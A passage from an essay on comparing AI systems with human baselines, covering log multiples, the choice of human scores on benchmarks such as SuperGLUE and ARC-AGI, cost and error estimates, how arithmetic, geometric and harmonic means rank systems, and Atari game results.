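The same result holds for averages. Over n tasks, the difference between the average log multiples of systems P and Q is the average of log(P/Q) across the tasks, which doesn't involve any human score. Changing one baseline shifts every system's average log multiple by the same amount, the change in the log baseline divided by n. With 20 tasks, making one baseline ten times as high lowers every average by 0.05 in base-10 logs, which divides every geometric mean by 1.12. The ranking of systems under a geometric mean therefore doesn't depend on the human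 baselines, but the ranking under a plain average of r can.

The same reasoning works for human-normalised scores, error ratios and odds ratios, because the human term is a separate factor in each. It fails when the score is capped, because a system already at the cap gains nothing from an easier baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize switched to an easier baseline on this later game benchmark, replacing the second-best player on each level with the median player.

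On ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, doubling or halving the baseline error rate moves the date when AI matches it by about two years. The reported human error rate was 5.1 per cent. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the best programs had about twice that error rate in 2013, matched it in 2015 and halved it in 2017. The essay calls twice the human error rate "beginner" level, but this is not the score of any group of beginners.

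### The width of the human range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects figures on how much people differ. In log units they look like this:

| Activity | Comparison | Factor | Log units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-metre sprint | fastest and mediocre runners | 2 | 0.30 |
| Mile | fastest and mediocre runners | 4 | 0.60 |
| Scientific output | most and least productive researchers in a laboratory | often 10 or more | 1 or more |
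| Programming | most and least productive programmers | about 10, disputed | 1 |
| Chess | world champion (2800) and beginner (800) | 100,000 in odds | 5 |

The research figure comes from a 1957 study by Shockley. If it is typical, a system that produces three times as much as the least productive researcher in a laboratory produces less than a third as much as the best one, so it could truthfully be described as either above or below human level. The chess figure instead comes from converting a 2,000-point rating gap into odds of winning with the Elo formula, and odds make differences look larger than running times do.

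These comparisons mostly involve people who already work in a field, so the whole population probably varies more. AI Impacts also says it is unclear how common tenfold differences are, or how much they reflect ability rather than learning. When the lowest score is zero, the range can't be measured in log units, because a ratio can't have zero as its denominator. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition, a third of the participants scored zero.

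Where human performance varies widely, the choice of baseline can change the date at which AI reaches human level by decades. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from a rating of 1300, one possible baseline, to 2800, the level of a world champion.

### Tries, tools, time and sample size

The crowd workers in *H-ARC* solved 47.8 per cent of the evaluation puzzles on the first try, 60.2 per cent within two tries and 64.2 per cent within three. Using their three-try score as the human baseline, instead of their one-try score, lowers every AI system's log multiple by 0.13. A fair comparison gives people and AI systems the same number of tries.

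The comparison also depends on which tools each side has, and it is increasingly hard to keep AI out of a human baseline. The 424 online participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI. The researchers disabled copy and paste, which makes heavy reliance on AI tedious but not impossible. In other cases, only the AI system has tools. In one ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, while the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

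A human baseline for time depends on how failed attempts are counted. For *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning, people recruited through the researchers' professional networks made 733 attempts and succeeded in 495. Only the successful attempts count towards the human times, so the baseline measures how long a problem takes someone who can solve it. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total time spent per solved problem was 1.48 times the average time of a successful attempt (733/495). Using that total as the baseline would raise an AI system's log multiple for speed by 0.17.

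*PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI-played characters stay consistent under questioning, interviewed people in five waves, reaching totals of 20, 30, 41, 53 and 63, and stopped when the averages no longer changed much. It compared each total with the one before, so by the last wave 53 of the 63 people were in both samples and a large difference was unlikely. Participants also recruited one another, and a stable average for such a group can still be wrong for other people.

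### How SuperGLUE got its human scores

SuperGLUE is a set of ten English language-understanding tests from 2019. AI systems soon passed its published human scores. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where those scores came from. Five of the ten tests show how much the methods for measuring human performance varied.

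| Test | Human answers | Questions people answered | Hourly pay | Human score | Best of the top five systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | majority of 5 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | majority of 5 | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | average of individual scores | 300 of 1,400 | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
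| MultiRC (questions that draw on several sentences) | majority of 4 | all 166 | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (reading with common-sense knowledge) | 2,257 crowd workers | all 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

The best systems outscored people on six of the ten tests. Declerck and colleagues object first that people and systems mostly weren't scored on the same set of questions, since the human score on seven of the ten tests came from a sample. On BoolQ, the sample was 3 per cent of the questions. A score of 89 on 100 questions has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 83 to 95, so the systems' lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance.

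They also blame some of the human errors on low pay and others on the answer keys. One MultiRC question asks what changes an object's motion, and its key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Unlike someone reading the question for the first time, a system trained on thousands of similar examples can learn the habits of the people who wrote the key.

Twenty-five participants at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen answered six items from WiC. The majority agreed with the official answer on only three. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole test, and they weren't a random sample, but a 14 to 11 split among experts suggests that an item has no single right answer. When an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, kept only the questions on which five people all agreed, the gap between people and systems widened by more than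 3 points on average, in favour of the people.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and that the data couldn't show the opposite either. This seems right for the narrow leads in the table. Among the faults, poor pay lowers the human score, while a majority vote raises it above that of a typical person. On BoolQ r is only 1.04, so any one of these faults could push it below 1. A system at three times human level would still be ahead after all of them were corrected.

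### The human figure for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, and its leaderboard lists a human panel at 100 per cent. This means that at least two people solved each task; no individual scored 100 per cent. The task selection guarantees the panel's score. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe testing 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions on a large pool of candidate tasks, then dropping those that fewer than two people had solved at least in part.

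The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues for a human baseline of about 53 per cent. It uses a chart to estimate that an average of 4.8 people solved each of the 120 tasks used for the leaderboard. ARC Prize's *arc agi 2 technical report* says about 9 or 10 people attempted each task, and 4.8 out of 9 is 53 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because if nine people each have a 53 per cent chance of solving any task, at least two of them will solve it 99 per cent of the time.

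The weak point of the 53 per cent figure is the number of attempts. Chollet and colleagues report that between 2 and 10 people attempted each task, and their totals of 13,405 attempts at 1,848 grids to be solved average 7.3 per grid. Dividing 4.8 by 7.3 gives 66 per cent. For the final benchmark, they report success rates of 66 per cent across all attempts and 75 per cent when averaged by task. The post's author suspects that the easier training tasks inflate the 75 per cent figure. At launch, eWeek reported a human average of 60 per cent.

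Other features of the study bias the rate in both directions. Looking at a task for more than 5 seconds counted as an attempt, so people who glanced at a task and moved on counted as failing it, which lowers the rate. They had reason to move on, because they had limited time and earned $5 for each task they solved. Dropping the tasks that people failed, however, raises the rate. A task that only one person in nine can solve still has a 26 per cent chance of being solved by at least two of nine testers, and so of staying in the benchmark. An average tester probably solves between half and two-thirds of the tasks.

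The next table applies three baselines to scores from November 2026 and, for Grok 4.7, September 2026, as listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| System | Score | Log multiple, H = 100% | Log multiple, H = 66% | Log multiple, H = 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | −0.02 | +0.16 | +0.26 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | −0.21 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 49.3% | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

If the human baseline is 100 per cent, no system can score above human level. The panel figure is useful for showing that the tasks are solvable, but using it as the denominator compares a team with a single system. A comparable AI figure would require running a system nine times on each task and counting the tasks it solved at least twice.

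### Effort and cost

A score doesn't include the cost of achieving it. In the expensive setting, o3 used about 24 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) on each public ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, at an estimated cost of $1,900. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Compared with the average crowd worker, o3 was therefore at 1.4 times human level by score and 1/380 of human level by cost, or +0.15 and −2.58 in log multiples. The cheap setting cost $167 a puzzle, which is a log multiple of −1.52 by cost.

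Whether o3 had reached human level on these puzzles depends on whether effort counts, so it is better to report the two multiples separately than to merge them into one number. The cost multiple also goes out of date quickly. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 52.9 per cent of the tasks on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 each. That is less than the $5 bonus that human testers earned for each task they solved.

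The AI cost and the human cost in a cost ratio both depend on how they are calculated. ARC Prize has repriced the o3 runs twice as OpenAI's price list changed. It now puts the expensive run on a smaller, semi-private set of puzzles at $4,560 a puzzle, while Chollet and colleagues estimate $20,000. Estimates of the human cost also vary. For ARC-AGI-2, eWeek reported $17 a task, more than three times the bonus. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize calculates that testers' session fees came to $12.78 per game attempted, while the electricity equivalent of their brains' energy use came to 0.067 cents. These figures differ by a factor of about 19,000, or 4.3 log units, which is wider than almost any gap between AI systems.

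### How error in the baseline carries over

Even with a settled definition, H is an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose its standard error is 20 per cent of its value and the standard error of the AI score is 10 per cent. Because ln r = ln A − ln H, and because small relative errors are about the same size as errors in the natural logarithm, the two combine as

√(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.224

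if they are independent. A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 times as far, which is 0.438 in natural logarithms. That is a factor of e^0.438 = 1.55 either way, or ±0.19 in the log multiple. A measured r of 1.3 is then compatible with anything from 0.84 to 2.0, and doesn't establish that the system is above human level.

The larger of the two errors accounts for most of the uncertainty. Halving the AI system's error from 10 to 5 per cent reduces the factor only from 1.55 to 1.50, whereas halving the human error from 20 to 10 per cent reduces it to 1.32. Running the AI system more often is cheap, but recruiting more people would reduce the uncertainty more.

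The number of people needed for a 20 per cent error depends on how much their times vary. If one standard deviation of their times on the log scale is a factor of two, 12 people are enough. With two people, as in *AppSci-Bench*, the same spread would give an error from the human times alone of a factor of about 2.6 either way, before any extra allowance for so small a sample.

An error in H is the same for every system measured against it, so it affects how the systems compare with humans but not how they rank against each other. Independent errors partly cancel when results are averaged across many tasks. If 25 log multiples are each uncertain by a factor of 1.55, their average is uncertain by a factor of 1.09. Averaging doesn't reduce an error common to all the baselines, such as one caused by recruiting every group from the same badly paid pool.

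### Standards for human baselines

Published recommendations agree on much of what a benchmark should disclose. Declerck and colleagues ask for the number of participants, their backgrounds and pay, the training and guidelines they received, how many of them answered each question, and how their answers were combined into one score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that a report claiming an expert baseline should name the experts' fields. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

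In a 2026 proposal, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Their most demanding comparison is with the 99th percentile of that sample. They considered using the best score instead, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The same problem affects any baseline defined as the best human score ever recorded.

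A representative sample suits tests of general abilities such as memory and attention, but it would be of little use for accounting, where most adults would score close to zero and the multiples would be enormous. Declerck and colleagues' more modest recommendation, to publish each person's answers, is therefore the most useful one for computing multiples. Anyone can then work out the average, the best individual or the majority vote, and see how much r changes between them. ARC Prize has released its human testing data for ARC-AGI-2, so both sides of the dispute over the 53 per cent can check the number of attempts.

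## Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of human multiples

An analyst who has a human multiple for each task usually wants to combine them into one number. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the same multiples can differ so much that one puts the AI system above human level and another puts it below. For example, a hypothetical system could have multiples of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 1.25, 2, 4 and 100 on eight tasks, making it worse than people on four tasks and better on the other four.

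| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | add the multiples and divide by 8 | 108.9 / 8 = 13.6 |
| Geometric mean | multiply them together and take the eighth root | 10^(1/8) = 1.33 |
| Harmonic mean | divide 8 by the sum of the reciprocals, 1/r | 8 / 18.81 = 0.43 |

The system is at almost 14 times human level by the arithmetic mean, a third above it by the geometric mean, and less than half of it by the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is 10 raised to the average of the multiples' base-10 logs. The eight logs add up to 1, so their average is 0.125, and 10^0.125 = 1.33.

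The averages differ because different tasks dominate them. The multiple of 100 makes up 92 per cent of the sum behind the arithmetic mean, which falls to 1.27 without that task. The harmonic mean uses the sum of the reciprocals, so the worst task dominates it, contributing 10 of the total of 18.81. For positive numbers that aren't all equal, the harmonic mean is always the lowest of the three and the arithmetic mean the highest.

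The three means differ little when the numbers are close together. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) compares them for two programs, one of which always runs at a speed of 1. If the other runs at 2, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33. If it runs at 1,000, they are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.0. Human multiples often cover a range that wide, so the choice of mean matters much more for them than for test scores between 70 and 100 per cent.

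### Swapping the roles

The reciprocals of the same eight results give human performance as a multiple of the AI system's: 10, 4, 2, 1.25, 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01.

| Average | AI as a multiple of human | Human as a multiple of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.6 | 2.35 |
| Geometric mean | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.43 | 0.073 |

By the arithmetic mean, the AI system is 13.6 times as good as people, and people are 2.35 times as good as the AI system. The harmonic mean puts each far below the other. Only the geometric mean is consistent in both directions, giving 0.75 one way and its reciprocal, 1.33, the other.

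Averaging the reciprocals arithmetically gives 18.81/8, which is the harmonic mean turned upside down. An arithmetic mean can therefore agree with itself after the swap only if it equals the harmonic mean, and that happens only when all the multiples are the same. Under the geometric mean, swapping the roles changes the sign of every log multiple. The average changes sign too, and converting it back gives the exact reciprocal. (The median can fail the test as well, since here it is 1.025 in both directions.)

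### The dispute over computer speeds

Computer engineers had this argument in the 1980s, when they compared machines by running a set of test programs and dividing each time by the time on a reference machine. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of these normalised times leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. One of their examples, which Smith reprints, has three processors and two programs. The first two rows of the table give the running times, and the rest give equally weighted averages of the normalised times. Lower is better in every row.

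| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to X | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to Y | 1.25 | 1 | 2.13 |
| Arithmetic mean, relative to Z | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| Geometric mean, relative to any of them | equal | equal | equal |

Under the arithmetic mean, whichever processor serves as the reference comes out fastest. The geometric mean rates all three the same whatever the reference.

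Smith objected that the three are not equally fast. Running each program once takes 60 units of time on X and on Z, but 90 on Y. In the original example, the first program has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. With those weights, Y is the fastest processor by geometric mean, at 23.0 against 26.4 for X and 30.3 for Z, but the slowest by average time, at 38 against 28 and 32. Smith granted that the geometric mean gives the same ranking whichever machine is the reference, but wrote that "it is consistently wrong". He considered the time a machine needs to finish a given amount of work the ultimate measure of its performance.

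His own example has three computers and two programs. Each program performs 100 million arithmetic operations, and speeds are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
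| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean puts the computer that takes longest in first place. The geometric mean ranks Computers 1 and 2 equally, although Computer 1 takes nine times as long. Only the harmonic mean ranks the computers in the same order as their total times, because when the programs contain equal work, the harmonic mean of the speeds is the total number of operations divided by the total time.

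When only two computers are compared, the geometric mean agrees with total time for some mix of programs. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, discusses a pair with the same ninefold gap in total time when each program runs once, and the same tie under the geometric mean. It calculates that their total times are equal when the first program runs 100 times for every run of the second. For three or more computers, in general no mix fits. With that same mix, Smith's Computers 1 and 2 both take 1,100 seconds, as the geometric mean predicts, but Computer 3 takes 2,020 seconds even though its geometric mean speed is 1.6 times theirs.

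Smith's remedy is to add up the times before normalising. For AI, that means dividing the total human hours by the total AI hours. This ratio also stays consistent under the role swap, because the two totals change places. But it requires the original hours, which a list of multiples doesn't contain. Smith acknowledged that Fleming and Wallace also accepted totals of raw times, so the disagreement was about how to handle results that had already been normalised.

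The dispute has continued. In the title of a 2024 article, Eeckhout wrote "R.I.P. geomean speedup" and recommended an "equal-work (or equal-time)" harmonic mean instead. The argument against the geometric mean is Smith's, that a speedup (old running time divided by new) should measure how much sooner a user's work will finish, and a product of speedups doesn't. Eeckhout's two qualifiers matter because the harmonic mean also depends on an assumption about the work. Suppose a user moves from Smith's Computer 1 to Computer 2, with speedups of 0.1 and 10 on the two programs. If both programs did equal work, as in the table, the user's work runs 9.1 times as fast. If both programs took equal time on Computer 1, the overall speedup is the harmonic mean of 0.1 and 10, which is 0.2. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

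### Why independent units lead to the geometric mean

The strongest argument for the geometric mean comes from measurement theory, the study of what numbers on different scales can be used for. In his lecture slides *Measurement of Pollution* (2009), the mathematician Fred Roberts calls a statement about measurements meaningful if changing the units can't turn it from true to false. Ranking agents by the plain average of their raw scores in *Singularity-Bench* fails this test, because converting dollars to cents reversed the order of two agents.

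Changing the units of the tasks does not change the order of two systems' geometric means. If the changes of units multiply both systems' scores on each task i by aᵢ, they multiply both geometric means by the nth root of a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ. In a list of human multiples, each human baseline acts as the unit for its task, so changing the baselines does not change the ranking of AI systems by geometric mean.

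Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, asked the general question of which formulas can merge several numerical judgements into one. They worked with conditions such as these:

- agreement, which means that if every score is x, the merged score is x;
- symmetry, which means that reordering the scores changes nothing;
- linear homogeneity, which means that multiplying every score by the same constant multiplies the merged score by it;
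- meaningfulness, given the type of scale behind each score.

Many combinations of conditions leave only the arithmetic mean, and even more leave only the geometric mean. A follow-up paper, *Determining merged relative scores* (1990), contains a theorem that makes the reasoning easy to follow for multiples. Let u be a continuous formula for merging positive scores, and suppose that its ranking of any two systems survives when each task's scores are multiplied by a positive constant of their own. Then u must have the form

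u = h(p₁^c₁ × p₂^c₂ × … × pₙ^cₙ)

where the p's are the scores, the c's are fixed exponents and h is a function that always rises or always falls. Symmetry forces the exponents to be equal. Agreement then forces h to undo the power, because u has to return x when every score is x. What remains is the nth root of the product, the geometric mean. Without symmetry the result is a weighted geometric mean.

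The theorem excludes the arithmetic mean because it assumes that each task's unit can change independently of the others. If all the scores are in hours, a change of unit multiplies them all by the same constant, so comparisons of arithmetic means or totals are meaningful. This was true of Smith's programs, so his objection is compatible with the theorem. The choice between them depends on whether the tasks have a common unit. Tests of poetry and plumbing do not, unless the analyst converts both into something like time or money.

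Roberts also warns that a meaningful comparison can still be a poor one. Early air-pollution indices added up the mass of all pollutants. The sum was valid because the masses shared a unit, but carbon monoxide accounted for over half of it. Weighting each pollutant by its harmfulness cut that share to just over 2 per cent. A total of hours has the same weakness if an hour saved on one task is worth far more than an hour saved on another.

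### Questions that each mean answers

Suppose the eight multiples are speeds, the AI system's work is as good as a person's, and every task takes a person one hour. A person does all eight in 8 hours. The AI system needs 10 + 4 + 2 + 1.25 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 18.8 hours. The ratio, 8/18.8 = 0.43, is the harmonic mean of the multiples. This is the right figure for an employer who would hand over the whole list and wants to know how much sooner or, as in this case, later it would be finished.

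The arithmetic mean is right if the AI system spends an hour on each task instead. People would need 108.9 hours to do the same work, 13.6 times the system's 8 hours. The task on which the system is 100 times as fast accounts for 100 of those hours, so the figure describes the human labour that the system's working day could replace only if there is demand for that much of the task. The University of Utah's *Metrics to Evaluate Performance*, a set of lecture slides on processors, draws the same distinction between programs that run for equal time and programs that do equal work. It says that every program contributes equally to the geometric mean, but that this mean does not represent the running time of any real workload.

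The geometric mean gives the typical factor between the system's performance and human performance when equal factors count equally. The table shows how this applies to two possible improvements to the system.

| Improvement | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | AI time saved on a one-hour human task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.6 | 1.33 | 0.43 | |
| best task, from 100 to 1,000 | 126.1 | 1.78 | 0.43 | about half a minute |
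| worst task, from 0.1 to 1 | 13.7 | 1.78 | 0.82 | 9 hours |

Both improvements are tenfold, so the geometric mean counts them equally. This makes it useful for comparing AI systems across unrelated benchmarks or tracking how fast the technology is improving, but a bad guide to how much time anyone will save.

Real jobs don't contain one of each task. If task i occurs nᵢ times, takes a person Hᵢ hours and takes the AI system Aᵢ hours, the multiple for the whole job is

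(n₁H₁ + n₂H₂ + …) / (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + …)

This is the harmonic mean weighted by each task's share of human hours. Suppose again that every task takes a person an hour, and that the task with a multiple of 4 occurs 40 times a month while the others occur once. People need 47 hours and the AI system needs 28.6, a multiple of 1.65. If the task with a multiple of 0.1 occurs 40 times instead, the AI system needs 408.8 hours and the multiple is 0.11. Changing only the frequencies changes the result by a factor of 14, more than most choices of human baseline would.

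These calculations assume that the AI system does everything. An employer who can divide the work would give it only the four tasks on which it is faster. With one of each task, people then spend 4 hours and the AI system 1.56, for a total of 5.56 hours instead of 8, so the work is done 1.44 times as fast if the tasks are done one after another. Raising every multiple below 1 to 1 and taking the harmonic mean gives the same answer. By this measure, a system at half of human level on a task counts the same as one at a thousandth.

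### Very low scores and zeros

The geometric mean depends on how small the worst multiple is. Lowering the worst of the eight multiples from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the mean from 1.33 to 0.75, which moves the system from above human level to below it, although the other seven results are unchanged. If any multiple is zero, the product of the eight is zero and so is the mean.

In the next table, the AI system has failed the first task completely and the analyst replaces the zero with a small floor value.

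| Value entered for the failed task | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.6 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 13.6 | 1.00 | 0.074 |
| 0.001 | 13.6 | 0.75 | 0.0079 |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 | 0.56 | 0.0008 |

With a floor of 0.01, the geometric mean puts the system exactly at human parity. A slightly higher floor puts it above parity, and a slightly lower one puts it below. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive, since it falls almost in proportion to the floor. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, because weak results add almost nothing to it.

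Every tenfold reduction of the floor divides the geometric mean by 10^(k/n), where k is the number of zeros and n the number of tasks. With one zero in 100 tasks, each such reduction lowers the mean by 2 per cent. With three zeros in eight tasks, it divides the mean by 2.4, and the average then mostly reflects the analyst's choice of floor. Publishing the average for two or three floors shows readers how much the result depends on that choice.

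The geometric mean can be useful even when many scores are low. Researchers test search engines on many queries, and many of the scores are close to zero. On such data, the arithmetic mean depends mainly on the easy queries, and *Score Aggregation Techniques in Retrieval Experimentation* found that an adjusted geometric mean ranks the engines more consistently.

### SuperGLUE's human score in 2021

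*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) was an early attempt to change how a leaderboard averages its scores. In May 2021, just after AI systems had overtaken the published human scores on SuperGLUE, Shavrina and Malykh recalculated the benchmark's results using the geometric and harmonic means. The language model DeBERTa led humans by 90.30 to 89.80 on the leaderboard's arithmetic mean, but trailed them by 87.60 to 88.73 on the geometric mean and by 86.89 to 87.96 on the harmonic mean. They concluded that AI had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

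Their figures suggest a different cause. The arithmetic means cover eight tests, while the geometric and harmonic means cover ten, including two diagnostic sets on which humans outscored DeBERTa (76.6 to 66.7 on one and 99.5 to 93.55 on the other). Calculating each mean on both lists of tests separates the effect of the type of mean from the effect of the choice of tests.

| Tests included | Mean | Humans | DeBERTa |
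|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | arithmetic | 89.79 | 90.29 |
| 8 | geometric | 89.09 | 89.90 |
| 10 | arithmetic | 89.44 | 88.26 |
| 10 | geometric | 88.73 | 87.60 |

DeBERTa leads on the eight tests and humans lead on the ten, whichever mean is used, so the choice of tests reversed the order. The two means differ by less than one point because the scores within each column are close together, as Smith's example with speeds of 1 and 2 would suggest. The recalculation is now only of historical interest, since the margins were small, the human scores were unreliable and later models are far stronger.

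### Model and expert speedups in software

The choice of mean matters more for benchmarks in which AI agents make software run faster, because speedups can differ by factors of thousands. Two such benchmarks from 2025 compare agents with the human experts who originally improved the same programs. Both use the harmonic mean, but at different stages.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a program and a speed test, and asks it to match an improvement that a human developer made. Each of the 102 tasks has several speed tests. For each test, *GSO* divides the running time of the human's version by the running time of the agent's version, then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios within the task. The agent passes if the mean is at least 0.95 and its program still gives correct results. The final score is the share of tasks passed, so *GSO* does not average the ratios across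 tasks.

They chose the harmonic mean because of cases such as speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests. The geometric mean is 10, although one of the tests now takes ten times as long. The harmonic mean is 0.2, which fails. Agents in their experiments did make changes of this kind, and a geometric mean would have given those changes high scores. They also tried a geometric mean with a penalty for uneven results, but it lowers an agent's score for a very large gain on one test as well as for a loss. With the simplest setting of the penalty, 0.1 and 1,000 would average 0.00025, far below the worse of the two. Large gains have little effect on the harmonic mean and slowdowns lower it sharply, which is what they wanted from a pass mark.

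In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) instead take the harmonic mean of the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, across 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries. If the expert made a program 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 1.2/5 = 0.24. If the agent's program fails its tests, they score the task as if the agent had left the program unchanged. No ratio can go below 0.001. They cite Smith and Eeckhout for the view that the harmonic mean is the most appropriate one for such ratios.

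The best system, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 0.225, so if each of the experts' versions ran for an hour, the agent's versions would run for 4.4 hours on average. Yet it beat the expert on 43 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52 per cent but scored only 0.148. GPT-5.2 therefore ranks higher by how often it beats the expert, but Claude 4.5 Opus would be the better choice for someone who has to run all the resulting programs.

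Ma and colleagues set the floor of 0.001 to stop near-zero ratios from dominating the mean, but it is too low to do that. Suppose an agent matches the experts on 497 tasks and scores at the floor on one. The harmonic mean is 498/(497 + 1,000) = 0.33. With a floor of 0.01 it would be 0.83, and with a floor of 0.0001 it would be 0.05. This can happen in practice, since the largest expert speedup in the set is about 249,000, and an agent needs a speedup of more than 249 on that task to score above the floor. The reciprocals of GPT-5.2's ratios add up to about 3,365 and those of Claude 4.5 Opus's to about 2,213. The difference of about 1,150 is only slightly more than the 1,000 that a single task at the floor contributes.

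A newer benchmark, *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by comparing agents with the original program instead of an expert. It has 32 tasks from scientific computing and counts a failed or slower program as a speedup of 1. This floor makes practical sense because a user who receives a broken program can keep running the old one. The main score is the average share of running time saved, which can be converted to the harmonic mean of the speedups. An average saving of 67.4 per cent corresponds to a harmonic mean of 1/(1 − 0.674) = 3.07.

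| Agent | Running time saved | Harmonic mean speedup | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46 | 3.94 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 saves more time, but Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher geometric mean speedup. The provider's safety system stopped three of Opus's runs, which count as speedups of 1. Counting them as 0.5 would lower Opus's geometric mean to 3.69 and put Sonnet ahead on both measures.

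## Outliers, medians and repeated runs: the Atari record

Since 2015, researchers have compared game-playing programs with the same small set of human results on Atari video games, and papers from 2026 still do. The programs use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward, here the game score. Their scores range from worse than random play to hundreds of times the human result, and the same program trained twice can finish with very different scores. The average, the median and the cap have all given misleading results on these games.

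### One tester and 49 games

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), a program that took only the screen pixels and the score as input and used the same settings for every game. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games, and reached over 75 per cent of a professional games tester's level on more than half of the 49. This percentage is a human-normalised score, with random play at 0 and the tester at 100 per cent, or 1.

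*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists DQN's results game by game. DQN reached 17.1 times the human tester's level on Boxing, 13.3 times on Breakout and 0.07 times on Asteroids. On the first 12 games in alphabetical order, its mean was 3.46 times the tester's level but its median was 0.69, and it beat the tester on only five of them.

The results also depended on where each game started. When the researchers started each game from a position that a human player had reached, instead of from the usual opening, DQN's score on Alien fell from 0.43 to 0.07. On Asterix it fell from 0.70 to slightly below random play, while on Assault it rose from 2.5 to 6.9.

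When the tester scores only slightly better than random play, small differences in score become large differences in the multiple, as in the basketball game Double Dunk. With the human starting positions, random play lost by 16.0 points on average and the tester lost by 14.4, so 1.6 points separate 0 from 1 on the scale. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), DQN's multiple on this game was −3.5 and an improved program's was 9.8. That difference alone would change an average over 57 games by 0.23. The tester's recorded score also varies between papers. A reprint of DQN's results in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) gives −15.5 under the usual start, while the Agent57 paper of 2020 uses −16.4. Agent57's multiple on the game is 13.7 with the first figure and 19.3 with the second.

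### Agent57 and the capped average

By 2020 several programs were far above the tester on most games, but all of them failed badly on a few. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the tester on all 57 games then in common use. The table compares its results on seven of the games with those of MuZero, another DeepMind program.

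| Game | Random play | Human tester | Agent57 | Agent57, multiple | MuZero, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 29 | 303 | 135,785 | 496 | 150 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 300,510 | 18.1 | 275 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 790 | 27.4 | 29.9 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 2,624 | 2.2 | 0.0003 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
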